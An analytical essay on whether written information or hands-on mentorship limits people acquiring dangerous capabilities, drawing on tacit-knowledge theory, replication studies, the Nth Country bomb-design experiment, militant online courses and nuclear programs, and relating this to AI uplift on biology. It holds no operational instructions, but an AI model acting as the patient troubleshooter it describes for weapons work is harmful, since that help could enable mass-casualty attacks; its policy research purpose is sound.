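# Mentorship or information: what limits the acquisition of dangerous technical capabilities

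## What the question asks, and the kinds of knowledge involved

People trying to build something technically difficult, such as a laser, an engineered microbe or a weapon, learn from papers, manuals and protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions), and from people who have done the work before and can explain why an attempt failed. Researchers who study how dangerous capabilities spread disagree about which of these two kinds of help is scarce. The answer now matters for AI policy because it affects which abilities of an AI model add to the danger and which only provide what people could already find in a library.

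One side holds that people who get the information will gain the capability. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, found this view throughout policy debates on synthetic biology, a field whose founders aimed to make living things easier to engineer. They describe, and dispute, the claim that online gene sequences, cheap DNA synthesis and standardized parts will "de-skill" biology until people outside professional laboratories can do what only professionals could do before. Much official thinking started from the same view. When Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) reviewed the literature in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they found proposals to control materials, keep malicious outsiders away, review individual pieces of research and educate scientists. None of the influential reports they list used the term "tacit knowledge",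 which refers to know-how that people have not written down.

The other side holds that information is plentiful and experienced people are scarce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues from the history of weapons programs that even a very detailed protocol records only part of what its writers knew, and that a reader without the rest will fail. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, writes that a would-be weapon builder would soon notice that "finding instructions isn't the hard part". Biologists learn by failing repeatedly beside someone who has done the work for years, which Olvera thinks makes the field closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences.

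A search engine supplies documents. A chatbot also supplies text, but its user can describe what happened at the bench, answer a question about it, and come back after another try. If the main limit was information, search engines had already supplied much of it, and AI makes the search quicker and easier. If people lacked access to someone experienced, a chatbot might supply what no earlier technology did. Skeptics usually offer the need for an experienced person as reassurance, but it is reassuring only as long as no machine can do that person's job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that researchers and policy experts worry that novices (people with little or no hands-on experience) will pick up dangerous skills through "interactive assistance".

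Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even faultless advice from a model is still only written instructions, which don't give anyone hands-on skill. The strength of this argument depends on what kind of knowledge the novice lacks.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a stranger can follow, such as a bus timetable. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. According to *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from a London School of Economics project on how facts travel, Polanyi thought philosophers had misunderstood science by studying the formulas that laboratories exchange and ignoring the skills people need to work in a laboratory.

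Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with cycling and swimming. Cyclists stay upright without being able to say how, and may even hold a quite wrong theory of how they do it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on many small particulars, such as shifts of weight, without attending to them. Attending to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman loses the stroke by watching the bat instead of the ball. Skilled people therefore have real knowledge that they cannot pass on as a list of its parts.

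Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same class. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. People likewise learn to identify plants and insects by practicing under a teacher. Recognizing a person is a similar skill. Polanyi mentions the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only in a film of him walking. Working out why an experiment failed seems to be a diagnosis of this kind. If so, books alone will teach it badly.

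Polanyi thought some of this could eventually be put into words. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and trainers can use the results, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining the acts. Polanyi left unclear how far such analysis could go. The LSE paper finds two readings of "unspecifiable" in Polanyi's writing: the rules of a skill work without anyone stating them, or, more strongly, nobody could state them. The paper concludes that the choice between these readings hardly matters for how facts travel, since either way the skill passes slowly from person to person. The choice matters a good deal more for AI, because a developer can put whatever an expert can state into a model's training data.

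### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist whose first study followed scientists trying to copy a new laser, divided Polanyi's category according to why the knowledge is unwritten. He set out the division in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and restated it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers.

Relational tacit knowledge is, in Collins's phrase, tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or has not realized that the other person needs to hear it. A neighbor's cake recipe can fail in your kitchen because she never thought to mention that her oven runs hot, or because she left out an ingredient on purpose, and one more sentence in the recipe would fix either problem.

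Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, as in the standard example of balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. Native speakers, for example, know which phrasings sound right without consulting a rule. Collins also uses the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging whether the finished loaf is acceptable depends on what a community expects of bread.

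Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that no one can now foresee how to do the same for collective knowledge. Cycling is an example of somatic knowledge. Polanyi wrote down a formula relating the curve a rider must take to speed and angle of imbalance, and Collins remarked that no human could ride by it but a fast enough robot might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's book, objects that this confuses the process of riding with the rider's knowledge of how to ride. In practice, writing down a bodily skill may allow an engineer to automate it without helping a human reader perform it.

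Writers on biological weapons use a related set of terms, which Revill and Jefferson adapted from Collins, and which Jefferson and colleagues also used. Weak tacit knowledge could in principle be written down but has not been, because the person who has it is unable or unwilling to do so, or because it is impractical. The neighbor's recipe is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge again means what a learner gets only by doing. Communal tacit knowledge arises when specialists from different fields work together, as in a restaurant kitchen where no single cook could run the evening's service. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that it tends to be lost when the team breaks up, because each member has only part of it.

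Communal knowledge, such as a team's shared practices, is much narrower than what Collins calls collective knowledge, such as a society's language. In their essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, note that communal knowledge may itself turn out to be weak or somatic. Collins's doubts that collective knowledge can ever be written down therefore do not apply to what a weapons team knows.

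### What is merely unwritten

Much tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they visit each other's laboratories. The first is tricks of the trade that the host had concealed or a journal had no room for. The second, which Collins calls mismatched salience, is details the host did not think to mention and the visitor did not know to ask about. The third is things that someone has to point at or let the visitor feel, and the fourth is habits that visitors copy without either side noticing their importance. Only the fifth, abilities like speaking grammatically, may be impossible to write down.

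Collins also describes how hard procedures become routine. Contact between people reveals hidden details, better science explains habits that nobody had understood, know-how spreads through a community without being put into words, and eventually someone packages the procedure so that users no longer need the know-how. Any of these changes can weaken a barrier that depends on tacit knowledge.

To the learner, however, the kinds look alike. Collins points out that relational knowledge feels just like the others until somebody states it, and until then the learner has to deal with a person who has it. This weakens an inference that both camps are tempted to draw from historical cases in which a group with good documents failed until an expert arrived. The expert mattered in such a case, but the case alone does not show whether the expert brought manual skill or a few facts that nobody had thought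 to write down. A chatbot could supply those facts if its training data contained them.

Diplomats have had trouble with the same distinction. Marris and colleagues quote a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which said that web technologies were helping to transfer tacit knowledge and that kits were making work easier for less skilled people. They reply that this is true of some weak tacit knowledge but ignores the skills people learn by trial and error or from a master. Revill and Jefferson likewise say that information technology only partly erodes tacit knowledge. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* acknowledges that it is an empirical question how much of a scientist's expertise nobody could ever write down. That question remains open.

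### Text, hands, diagnosis and means

Arguments about tacit knowledge often conflate four things: having the text, having the manual skill, being able to diagnose failure, and having the materials and an organization to use them. A builder can have any one of these without the others.

Having the text means having complete, correct instructions and understanding them. Those instructions still reflect the laboratory where they were written. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that readers must adapt a protocol to their own equipment, surroundings and expertise.

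Opinions differ on how hard the manual skills are to learn. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette (move small, measured amounts of liquid) correctly. A reader with experience of handling DNA commented on Olvera's essay that this is somewhat exaggerated, and that ordinary coordination is enough for most such work. Jia and colleagues agree with the reader. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without.

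Their estimate for diagnosis is very different. A beginner learns to spot common failures, whose remedies are in print, within weeks or months, but takes years to learn to explain a failure that no document covers. These figures are practitioners' judgments and are not based on a trial. Still, the gap between days and years is wide enough that one phrase should not cover both. Jia and colleagues also point out that some expert judgment, however slow to acquire, may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome.

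Interactive troubleshooting and mentorship are both related to diagnosis. Interactive troubleshooting means working out why a particular attempt failed through questions, answers and new tries. Mentorship is broader and means help from an experienced person who sees the learner's work and responds to it over time. In cases of mismatched salience, a mentor at the bench may notice something the learner would never have reported, whereas an adviser who depends on the learner's description has to think to ask about it.

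Materials and organization are another separate requirement. Marris and colleagues point to research on state programs showing that each stage of weapons work needs different specialists and its own local structure, so even people with good advice would still have to assemble a team and keep it together.

### Bottleneck and uplift

A bottleneck is the step where an improvement would most raise the chance of success, given all the other steps. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a group has a 90 percent chance of getting adequate text, 50 percent of acquiring the hand skill, 10 percent of diagnosing its failures in time, and 50 percent of securing materials and holding an organization together. If it needs all four and they are independent, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, a little over 2 percent. Perfect text would raise that to 2.5 percent, while a 50 percent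 chance of timely diagnosis would raise it to about 11 percent. In general, adding *d* to a step's probability *p* multiplies the overall chance by 1 + *d*/*p*, so the same improvement helps most where *p* is lowest.

The limiting factor depends on the group. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill, while a group that cannot get materials has zero chance at that step, and so zero chance overall, whatever advice it gets. Real steps are also not independent, because people who understand their failures improve their hands-on skill faster. Repeated attempts change the calculation further.

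Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than they would without it. A person can make a first attempt at a task only once, so experimenters compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. The group without the model still needs ordinary internet access, because otherwise the measured uplift would include information that people could have found for themselves.

A model can provide large uplift on one step while hardly benefiting the finished project. In the invented example, a model that perfects the text would do well on a test of written knowledge but add less than half a percentage point to the group's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* makes a related point that current biology benchmarks test factual knowledge and short digital tasks, but not the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. A model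 that was better only at diagnosing failures might score no higher than its predecessor on a test of facts but still help the group far more.

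## How far documents alone take people

If a lack of documents were the main limit, people with good documents and ordinary competence would usually succeed. Published science is a fair test of this because journal articles are supposed to contain enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work. The people who try are professionals with equipment, money and no need for secrecy.

### Repeating published cancer experiments

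From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. For each paper, the team drafted a full protocol, sent it to expert reviewers, and began laboratory work only after a journal accepted the plan. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) counts the problems at each stage.

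The team could not plan any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. Seventeen needed only a few clarifications, 77 needed some, and 99 needed moderate to extreme help. In one mild case, the paper lacked catalog numbers and a few machine settings. In one of the worst cases, the paper also left out how many cells the researchers injected, on which days they took measurements, and how they calculated the reported ratios.

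The original scientists presumably knew nearly all of this and could have written it down, which makes it relational knowledge in Collins's terms. At this stage, the papers mostly lacked information. The zero out of 193 is therefore evidence against the view that published documents are enough, but only weak evidence that the missing part has to come from a teacher.

The team then wrote to the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments and unhelpful or silent for 32 percent. One reply to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used". Workload explains little of the difference in helpfulness, since authors who received bigger requests were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.20).

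The 87 experiments that got as far as an accepted protocol matter more for the question of mentorship, because their instructions were probably better than any a novice will ever have. Experts had checked every step, the journal had invited the original authors to take part in the review, and the laboratories often had the original materials too. Of the 76 experiments the laboratories started, only 25 ran as written. The other 51 needed changes, and the laboratories made all the necessary changes in just 21. They finished 50 experiments, about a quarter of the original 193.

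In one experiment the mice developed the disease, but the tumor cells, which should have glowed brightly enough to measure, gave no detectable light. The laboratory picked out brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and got its result. In another, too few cells took up and expressed an added gene. The team tried new cells, new genetic material, and changes that the original authors suggested, but gave up as the costs mounted. That failure counts against the idea that an experienced adviser is all a struggling experimenter needs, although the original authors apparently gave their advice from a distance. Errington and colleagues also found no relation between how much a protocol needed to change and how fully the laboratory could change it, so laboratories failed to fix small problems about as often as large ones.

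Experts did not reliably foresee problems either. Reviewers of one protocol raised no objection to using different cell lines of the same disease while the plan could still be changed. When the replication failed to match the original, reviewers decided that the cell lines might be the reason. They may have been right, or they may have been defending a finding they believed in.

The low completion rate makes documents look weaker than they are. The team dropped some viable experiments to save money, and it waited more than a year for a legal agreement over one material before making its own copy. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that four of the papers ended with no experimental outcome after work had started, and that others stalled on what it calls mundane technical problems. Some of the original findings may also have been false, in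 which case know-how would not have helped to reproduce them.

The replicators also had a stricter task than most builders, because they had to repeat a particular experiment faithfully. Someone who only wants a working result can substitute any method that produces it. In one case the laboratory itself had to make a substitution, filling the gaps in a paper with its own standard technique. A trained reader can work from a surprisingly incomplete document this way, but a novice has no standard technique to fall back on and gets stuck.

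### The Nth Country Experiment

The favorite example on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state might next acquire the bomb. In 1964 the US nuclear weapons design laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) gives the popular reading, that three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb.

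David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just earned doctorates at Berkeley and Illinois, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined full-time the following March, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons, but "no nuclear knowledge" slightly overstates their inexperience, since Selden had taken a one-semester course in nuclear physics and Dobson had learned some of the subject for a thesis. Livermore expected the project to last a year, but it ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing reports.

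The project's three physicists were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, according to James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited its reports. When officials asked him whether any three physicists could have done the work, he suggested not. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government records, released a transcript of the exchange.

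*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the operating rules, which pose the more serious problem for the popular reading. The designers could send written requests to a committee of laboratory staff for literature searches, calculations and experiments. They would describe a test, and the staff would send back a result as if someone had carried it out. The designers wrote that the committee "simulated the support groups" that a real country would have had. The first such requests date from 1965, and the project closed with an imagined test of the finished design. The designers therefore had a good deal more than documents, because they could also troubleshoot with experts, though only in a limited way.

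*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) shows how little help the staff gave the designers. The staff had orders to answer exactly what the designers asked and to volunteer nothing. Frank compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that yes, this road goes to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way. Dobson and Selden said that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions.

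Having to put requests in writing made the work harder. The designers reported that early on they were so conscious of their ignorance that they delayed some requests and never sent others, for fear of looking foolish. Later they spent a lot of time wording requests so that the staff could understand what they wanted. Frank thought they had missed the vital experience of explaining and defending their ideas to equally talented colleagues with different training. The committee reported outcomes as a laboratory would, but withheld what a mentor would have added, such as a warning that the designers were asking about the wrong thing.

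The rule about writing was meant to stop knowledge leaking through, in Frank's phrase, "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". But the designers worked inside the laboratory's fence, and they kept a record of such cues. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had been sent out too early, and they concluded that the seminar's subject must matter to the laboratory. An outsider with the same books would not have had these cues.

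The designers were also poor judges of their own progress. Late in 1965 they had a version they might have submitted, and they believed a month or two more of calculation would settle it. The work took much longer and led them to a level of understanding they hadn't known existed. They wrote that they would have submitted a version based on their earlier understanding if they had realized how long it would take. Even very able readers working mostly from documents can be badly mistaken about how much they have left to learn.

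The quality of the design is disputed. The designers considered it credible even without a real test. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed it, using computer codes that the designers didn't have, disagreed with two of their numbers and wrote that confidence in the predicted yield seemed unwarranted. Government censors removed most of the rest of the review. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, went through what was left and found no evidence that the design was a success, except that Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had said afterward the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

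Records the National Security Archive has since published weaken that conclusion. In them, Frank tells officials outright that the experiment succeeded, and a State Department notice from the time describes the design as workable. So Livermore did regard it as a success, but the calculations behind that verdict are still secret, and the doubts in the review remain.

The project produced only a paper design, and Wellerstein remarks that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with making one. The rules let the participants assume they could have any material made into any shape, and the organizers excluded the production of nuclear material from the project. A cost estimate attached to the report was based on several hundred staff for the plants that produce that material.

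Wellerstein is right about that, but the experiment still suggests that well-selected physicists can get through most of the intellectual work with a good library and someone to report the results of their tests, even if that person is determined not to be helpful. It did not test what people could do with the library alone. Frank did not conclude that information is enough, telling the officials that although stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, most technical people would think it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding.

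### Manuals, camps and an online course

Researchers on terrorism can't run a trial like Livermore's, so they rely on interviews, court files and militants' online posts. In *Beyond the Internet*, Michael Kenney (2010) used two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that a manual can set out in steps. *Mētis* is practical knowledge that people gain by doing, and it varies from place to place. Kenney argued that the Internet spreads techne well but mētis badly, disputing a conventional view that militants could train online without camps or practical experience.

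The argument rests on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which Kenney describes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Kenney interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concluded that militants had learned mostly through hands-on training from other militants, and that the Internet had played a small part.

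Kenney compares two British plots. Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, while petty criminals with much less schooling carried out the London transport bombings of 2005, in which 56 people died. General education evidently doesn't substitute for experience in the specific craft. But two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan and all of them had grown up in Britain, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of training from that of knowing the country. Kenney leans toward local knowledge as the explanation and treats the training as a complement to it.

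In other cases, *mētis* has little to do with technical skill. Two veteran fighters whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the attacks of September 11, 2001, struggled to learn English and to rent an apartment in California, so men who had lived for years in Germany took over the role. The Madrid bombers of 2004 drew on contacts from the drug trade. No manual removes obstacles like these. But a plotter who can't work out why a device failed and a plotter whose neighbors become suspicious both lack *mētis* in Kenney's sense, and technical advice would help only the first. Kenney gives good reason to think that manuals alone rarely produce an attack, but the evidence is much less informative about what a patient technical adviser would add.

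Kenney notes that militants must practice to become competent, and that practice exposes them to the police. Some trainers therefore let students use live weapons or explosives only on the last day. Even with excellent protocols, the cancer laboratories spent an average of 90 weeks on the experimental phase, adjusting and trying again. People in hiding have worse documents than those laboratories and can make far fewer attempts.

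In *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008), the Norwegian terrorism researcher Anne Stenersen found a vast amount of training literature online but few organized efforts by al-Qaeda to teach with it. The Internet was a "resource bank" that self-radicalized sympathizers largely ran and used on their own.

By 2011 some sympathizers were trying to teach. *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (Stenersen, 2013) follows a course on a militant discussion forum in which an anonymous organizer posted lessons, set homework and answered questions, both publicly and by private message. The organizer claimed to be passing on the work of a better-known instructor, who dropped out after two weeks for lack of Internet access. The organizer continued alone, posting ten lessons in all, but vanished about a month after the course began, and the course ended.

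The thread received more than 19,000 views over the following months. Fifty-eight members posted in it, nine of them more than ten times, and six submitted exam answers. Stenersen calls such courses an extremely marginal phenomenon, though not one to ignore. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the six gained new abilities, because the participants were anonymous, part of the teaching took place in private, and the exam tested only written answers.

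Stenersen's conclusion differs from Kenney's. In Stenersen's view, the forum's strength was interaction rather than technical content, which a determined person could find in libraries and open literature. The interaction served people who lacked the skill or patience to do their own research and often did not know where to start. The forum's weakness was that it depended on one or two instructors, who came and went. Stenersen cites educational research that finds online teaching as effective as classroom teaching when teachers do it properly, and argues that militants who organized it properly would be more dangerous.

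Kenney and Stenersen agree that manuals had done little but disagree about why. Kenney suggests that militants made poor use of online training because it has limited value as a source of operational knowledge. Stenersen attributes a large part of the failure to a lack of steady teaching. The record up to 2011 fits both accounts, but they differ on what would happen if someone supplied that teaching. On Kenney's view, learners would still lack most of what they need, while on Stenersen's, many of them would get further. An AI model can keep teaching beyond the first month, which makes this disagreement more important than it looked at the time.

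Two al-Qaeda members in Stenersen's study show how much the usefulness of documents depends on the reader. In 2001 Jose Padilla proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he found on the Internet. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a senior planner, told him to attempt a conventional attack with a better chance of success. Dhiren Barot, based in Britain, spent months with scientific articles, library books and manuals, and produced a plan that Stenersen considers viable, although Barot never carried it out. Both men had access to open sources, but only Barot could weigh one source against another. Padilla needed an experienced person to tell him that his idea was hopeless. This somewhat supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's worry that novices can't tell good advice from bad, but it also shows that an adviser can correct at least the grossest mistakes in a single conversation, or something close to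 it.

### What the record of plots leaves out

All of the evidence about violent groups has a selection problem. Attacks make the news, and failed plots become public when police make arrests and prosecutors bring charges. People leave almost no trace if they download a manual, find it baffling and give up, or if they never start because they expect to fail. Any success rate based on known plots leaves out most of the people who tried to learn.

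Even a complete list of successful attacks would be misleading, because it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 people succeed using manuals alone, and 8 of 20 succeed after personal training. The trained people are four times as likely to succeed, but most of the successes are self-taught, so a list of successes might make training seem unimportant. To compare documents with teaching, a researcher has to know how many people tried each way, and nobody knows this for violent groups.

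These gaps bias the evidence in more than one direction. If quiet dropouts are common, documents are even less effective than the known plots imply, and many more people tried and failed than the few lone attackers who succeeded without training. But police are more likely to catch clumsy plotters, so court files probably make plotters in general look less competent than they are. Intelligence services are also more likely to notice people who travel to camps or contact known militants, so a sample drawn from their files will contain too many people who learned in person and too few who read at home. This may partly explain Kenney's finding that learning was mostly hands-on. Most of these militants also worked in small groups, unlike Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that had trained scientists among its members.

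Stenersen's forum is valuable partly because it provides rare evidence about people who drop out. It had 58 posters and some 19,000 views, a ratio of about 0.3 percent, but this doesn't give a dropout rate because one person may open a page many times and some of the visitors were surely researchers and police. About one in ten of those who posted got as far as the exam. The cancer project is the best of the three bodies of evidence on how often good documents suffice, because the team chose its papers in advance and reported on all of them, including the unsuccessful ones. However, it studied professionals doing experiments that nobody would use as a weapon.

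Violent groups have become harder to observe since then. In a later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, Stenersen reports that self-study is still the most common way militants learn online, and that the teaching material has improved, which helps lone actors in particular. Interactive sessions seem rarer on open platforms than before. They have probably moved to encrypted apps, where researchers can't count the students or see what they learned.

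## Skills that pass from person to person

Scientists are easier to study than militants because a sociologist can visit every laboratory working on a problem, ask who taught whom, and see whether the apparatus works.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had first run two years earlier. Physicists elsewhere wanted one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of that was for parts any laser laboratory already owned. Someone who had built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill of building the laser reached Britain.

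By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each one who else was working on it, then looked for others by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching citations. He found none. His survey includes laboratories that were still struggling, so it avoids much of the selection problem in studies of terrorism.

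None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, someone moved to another laboratory for an extended stay. One visit was often not enough, and laboratories that failed afterward went back or phoned with more questions.

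Some of what they lacked was very simple. One source laboratory had supplied equations for the shape of a metal part and had given the impression that the part must be extremely precise. A laboratory that tried to make it could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had filed the part roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success. One more sentence would have supplied this relational knowledge, and Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

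Scientists also withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove the work was done but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, much as the Livermore committee did with its bomb designers. A later article on the laser was far more complete, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

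Even a perfectly candid builder could not have written a complete manual for the laser. One developer told Collins of having four theories of how it worked that contradicted each other. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

Collins also found that every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own. Two of his informants had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. This is evidence against the idea that an AI model could replace a mentor, since a model is trained on a large amount of text but has never built anything. But two anecdotes are weak evidence, and the people who tried to teach without having built a laser may only have lacked a few facts that the builders had never thought to mention.

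Collins acknowledges that he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was so new that nobody had picked up its unwritten habits as a student, and much of the skill was visible in the hardware. In an older field, newcomers would have learned more of the skill during their training and needed fewer visits.

### Measuring sapphire

For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals rang for a very long time once set vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and the Moscow figures went as high as 400 million. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q, but laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia could not get values close to the Russian ones, and some Western scientists doubted them.

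Collins devised his list of five kinds of knowledge to explain this case. Events were more complicated than the usual short version, in which Western scientists failed until they worked beside the Russians. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterward a Moscow scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 arrangements on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and failed again. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

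Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 and worked with the Glasgow group for 90 hours in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 100 million, the first such measurement in the West. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Within days of arriving in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results, although they had not seen a single high reading, because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. They kept believing them through months of failure. The group's leader told Collins that "the thing that we learned most of all was patience". The Glasgow group had tended to accept a figure after a morning of consistent readings, but Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed one. He also showed them how to make each attempt quicker by settling for a poorer vacuum until the final measurement.

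The Moscow group's book already contained some of what the Glasgow group was missing. It mentioned a film of fat on the thread that held the crystal, and it included a diagram with a very short thread. Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. The Glasgow group used much longer threads until Checkhov showed them his own, and only then did they learn that the short thread in the diagram mattered.

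Collins proposes publishing part of what a mentor contributes. Authors could report how many attempts their first success took and how many a typical success still takes, so that readers would know how long to keep trying. In his invented example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success and now needs around seven runs per success. The proposal implies that some of the benefit of personal contact is plain information that scientists customarily leave out of their papers.

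Contact was not strictly necessary either. In July 1999, a month after the Glasgow success, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using a different support material. Collins accepts that scientists can repeat a difficult measurement by inventing a new method or reinventing the old one. Working beside Checkhov was faster, though it still took a year.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

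If some skills exist only in the people who practice them, they can die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the bomb could therefore be uninvented in a limited sense, contrary to the belief that the world can never get rid of the knowledge of how to make it. Physics textbooks would survive a long period of disarmament. But if design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to pass on the designers' know-how, and later engineers would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it.

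*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the full study, which draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer with a good background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. Design programs could have a million lines of code, but the interviewees insisted that designers learned when to trust the output by working under senior colleagues and seeing test results. One of them had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but found it impossible because it was "too dynamic."

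After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, the pool of people with experience developing them shrank. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, said that one bus could carry everyone still working there who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment.

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against taking the interviews at face value. Weapons designers were resisting a ban on nuclear testing at the time, which gave them a strong incentive to say that only experienced people who kept testing could do the work. The designers had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons, where small errors matter most. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in the study that simpler designs may depend much less on judgment. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that nothing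 they found rules out someone putting together a crude device reasonably quickly.

The history of the wartime bomb project is less open to the charge of self-interest. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. An early plan for the whole laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics was largely known at the start, and most of the unexpected work was engineering, which shows how badly experts can underestimate practical work. But no earlier program existed to provide a teacher, so this history can't tell us whether the work needed one.

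Later programs give a better test, since some of them could learn from people who had already built a bomb. The table lists MacKenzie's dates for the first five countries to detonate one.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Close contact with earlier designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No, but it had stolen documents |
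| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No |

Personal contact with the American bomb project does not seem to have been decisive, since Britain had more of it than the Soviet Union but took longer to build a bomb. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory so that their colleagues could duplicate the American bomb. The Soviet Union had only papers from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Other differences probably outweighed the contact. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work and had fewer resources for producing nuclear material.

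Documents also gave the Soviet bomb program only limited help. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, recalled that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The information did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Khariton had to justify his initial request for 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master it.

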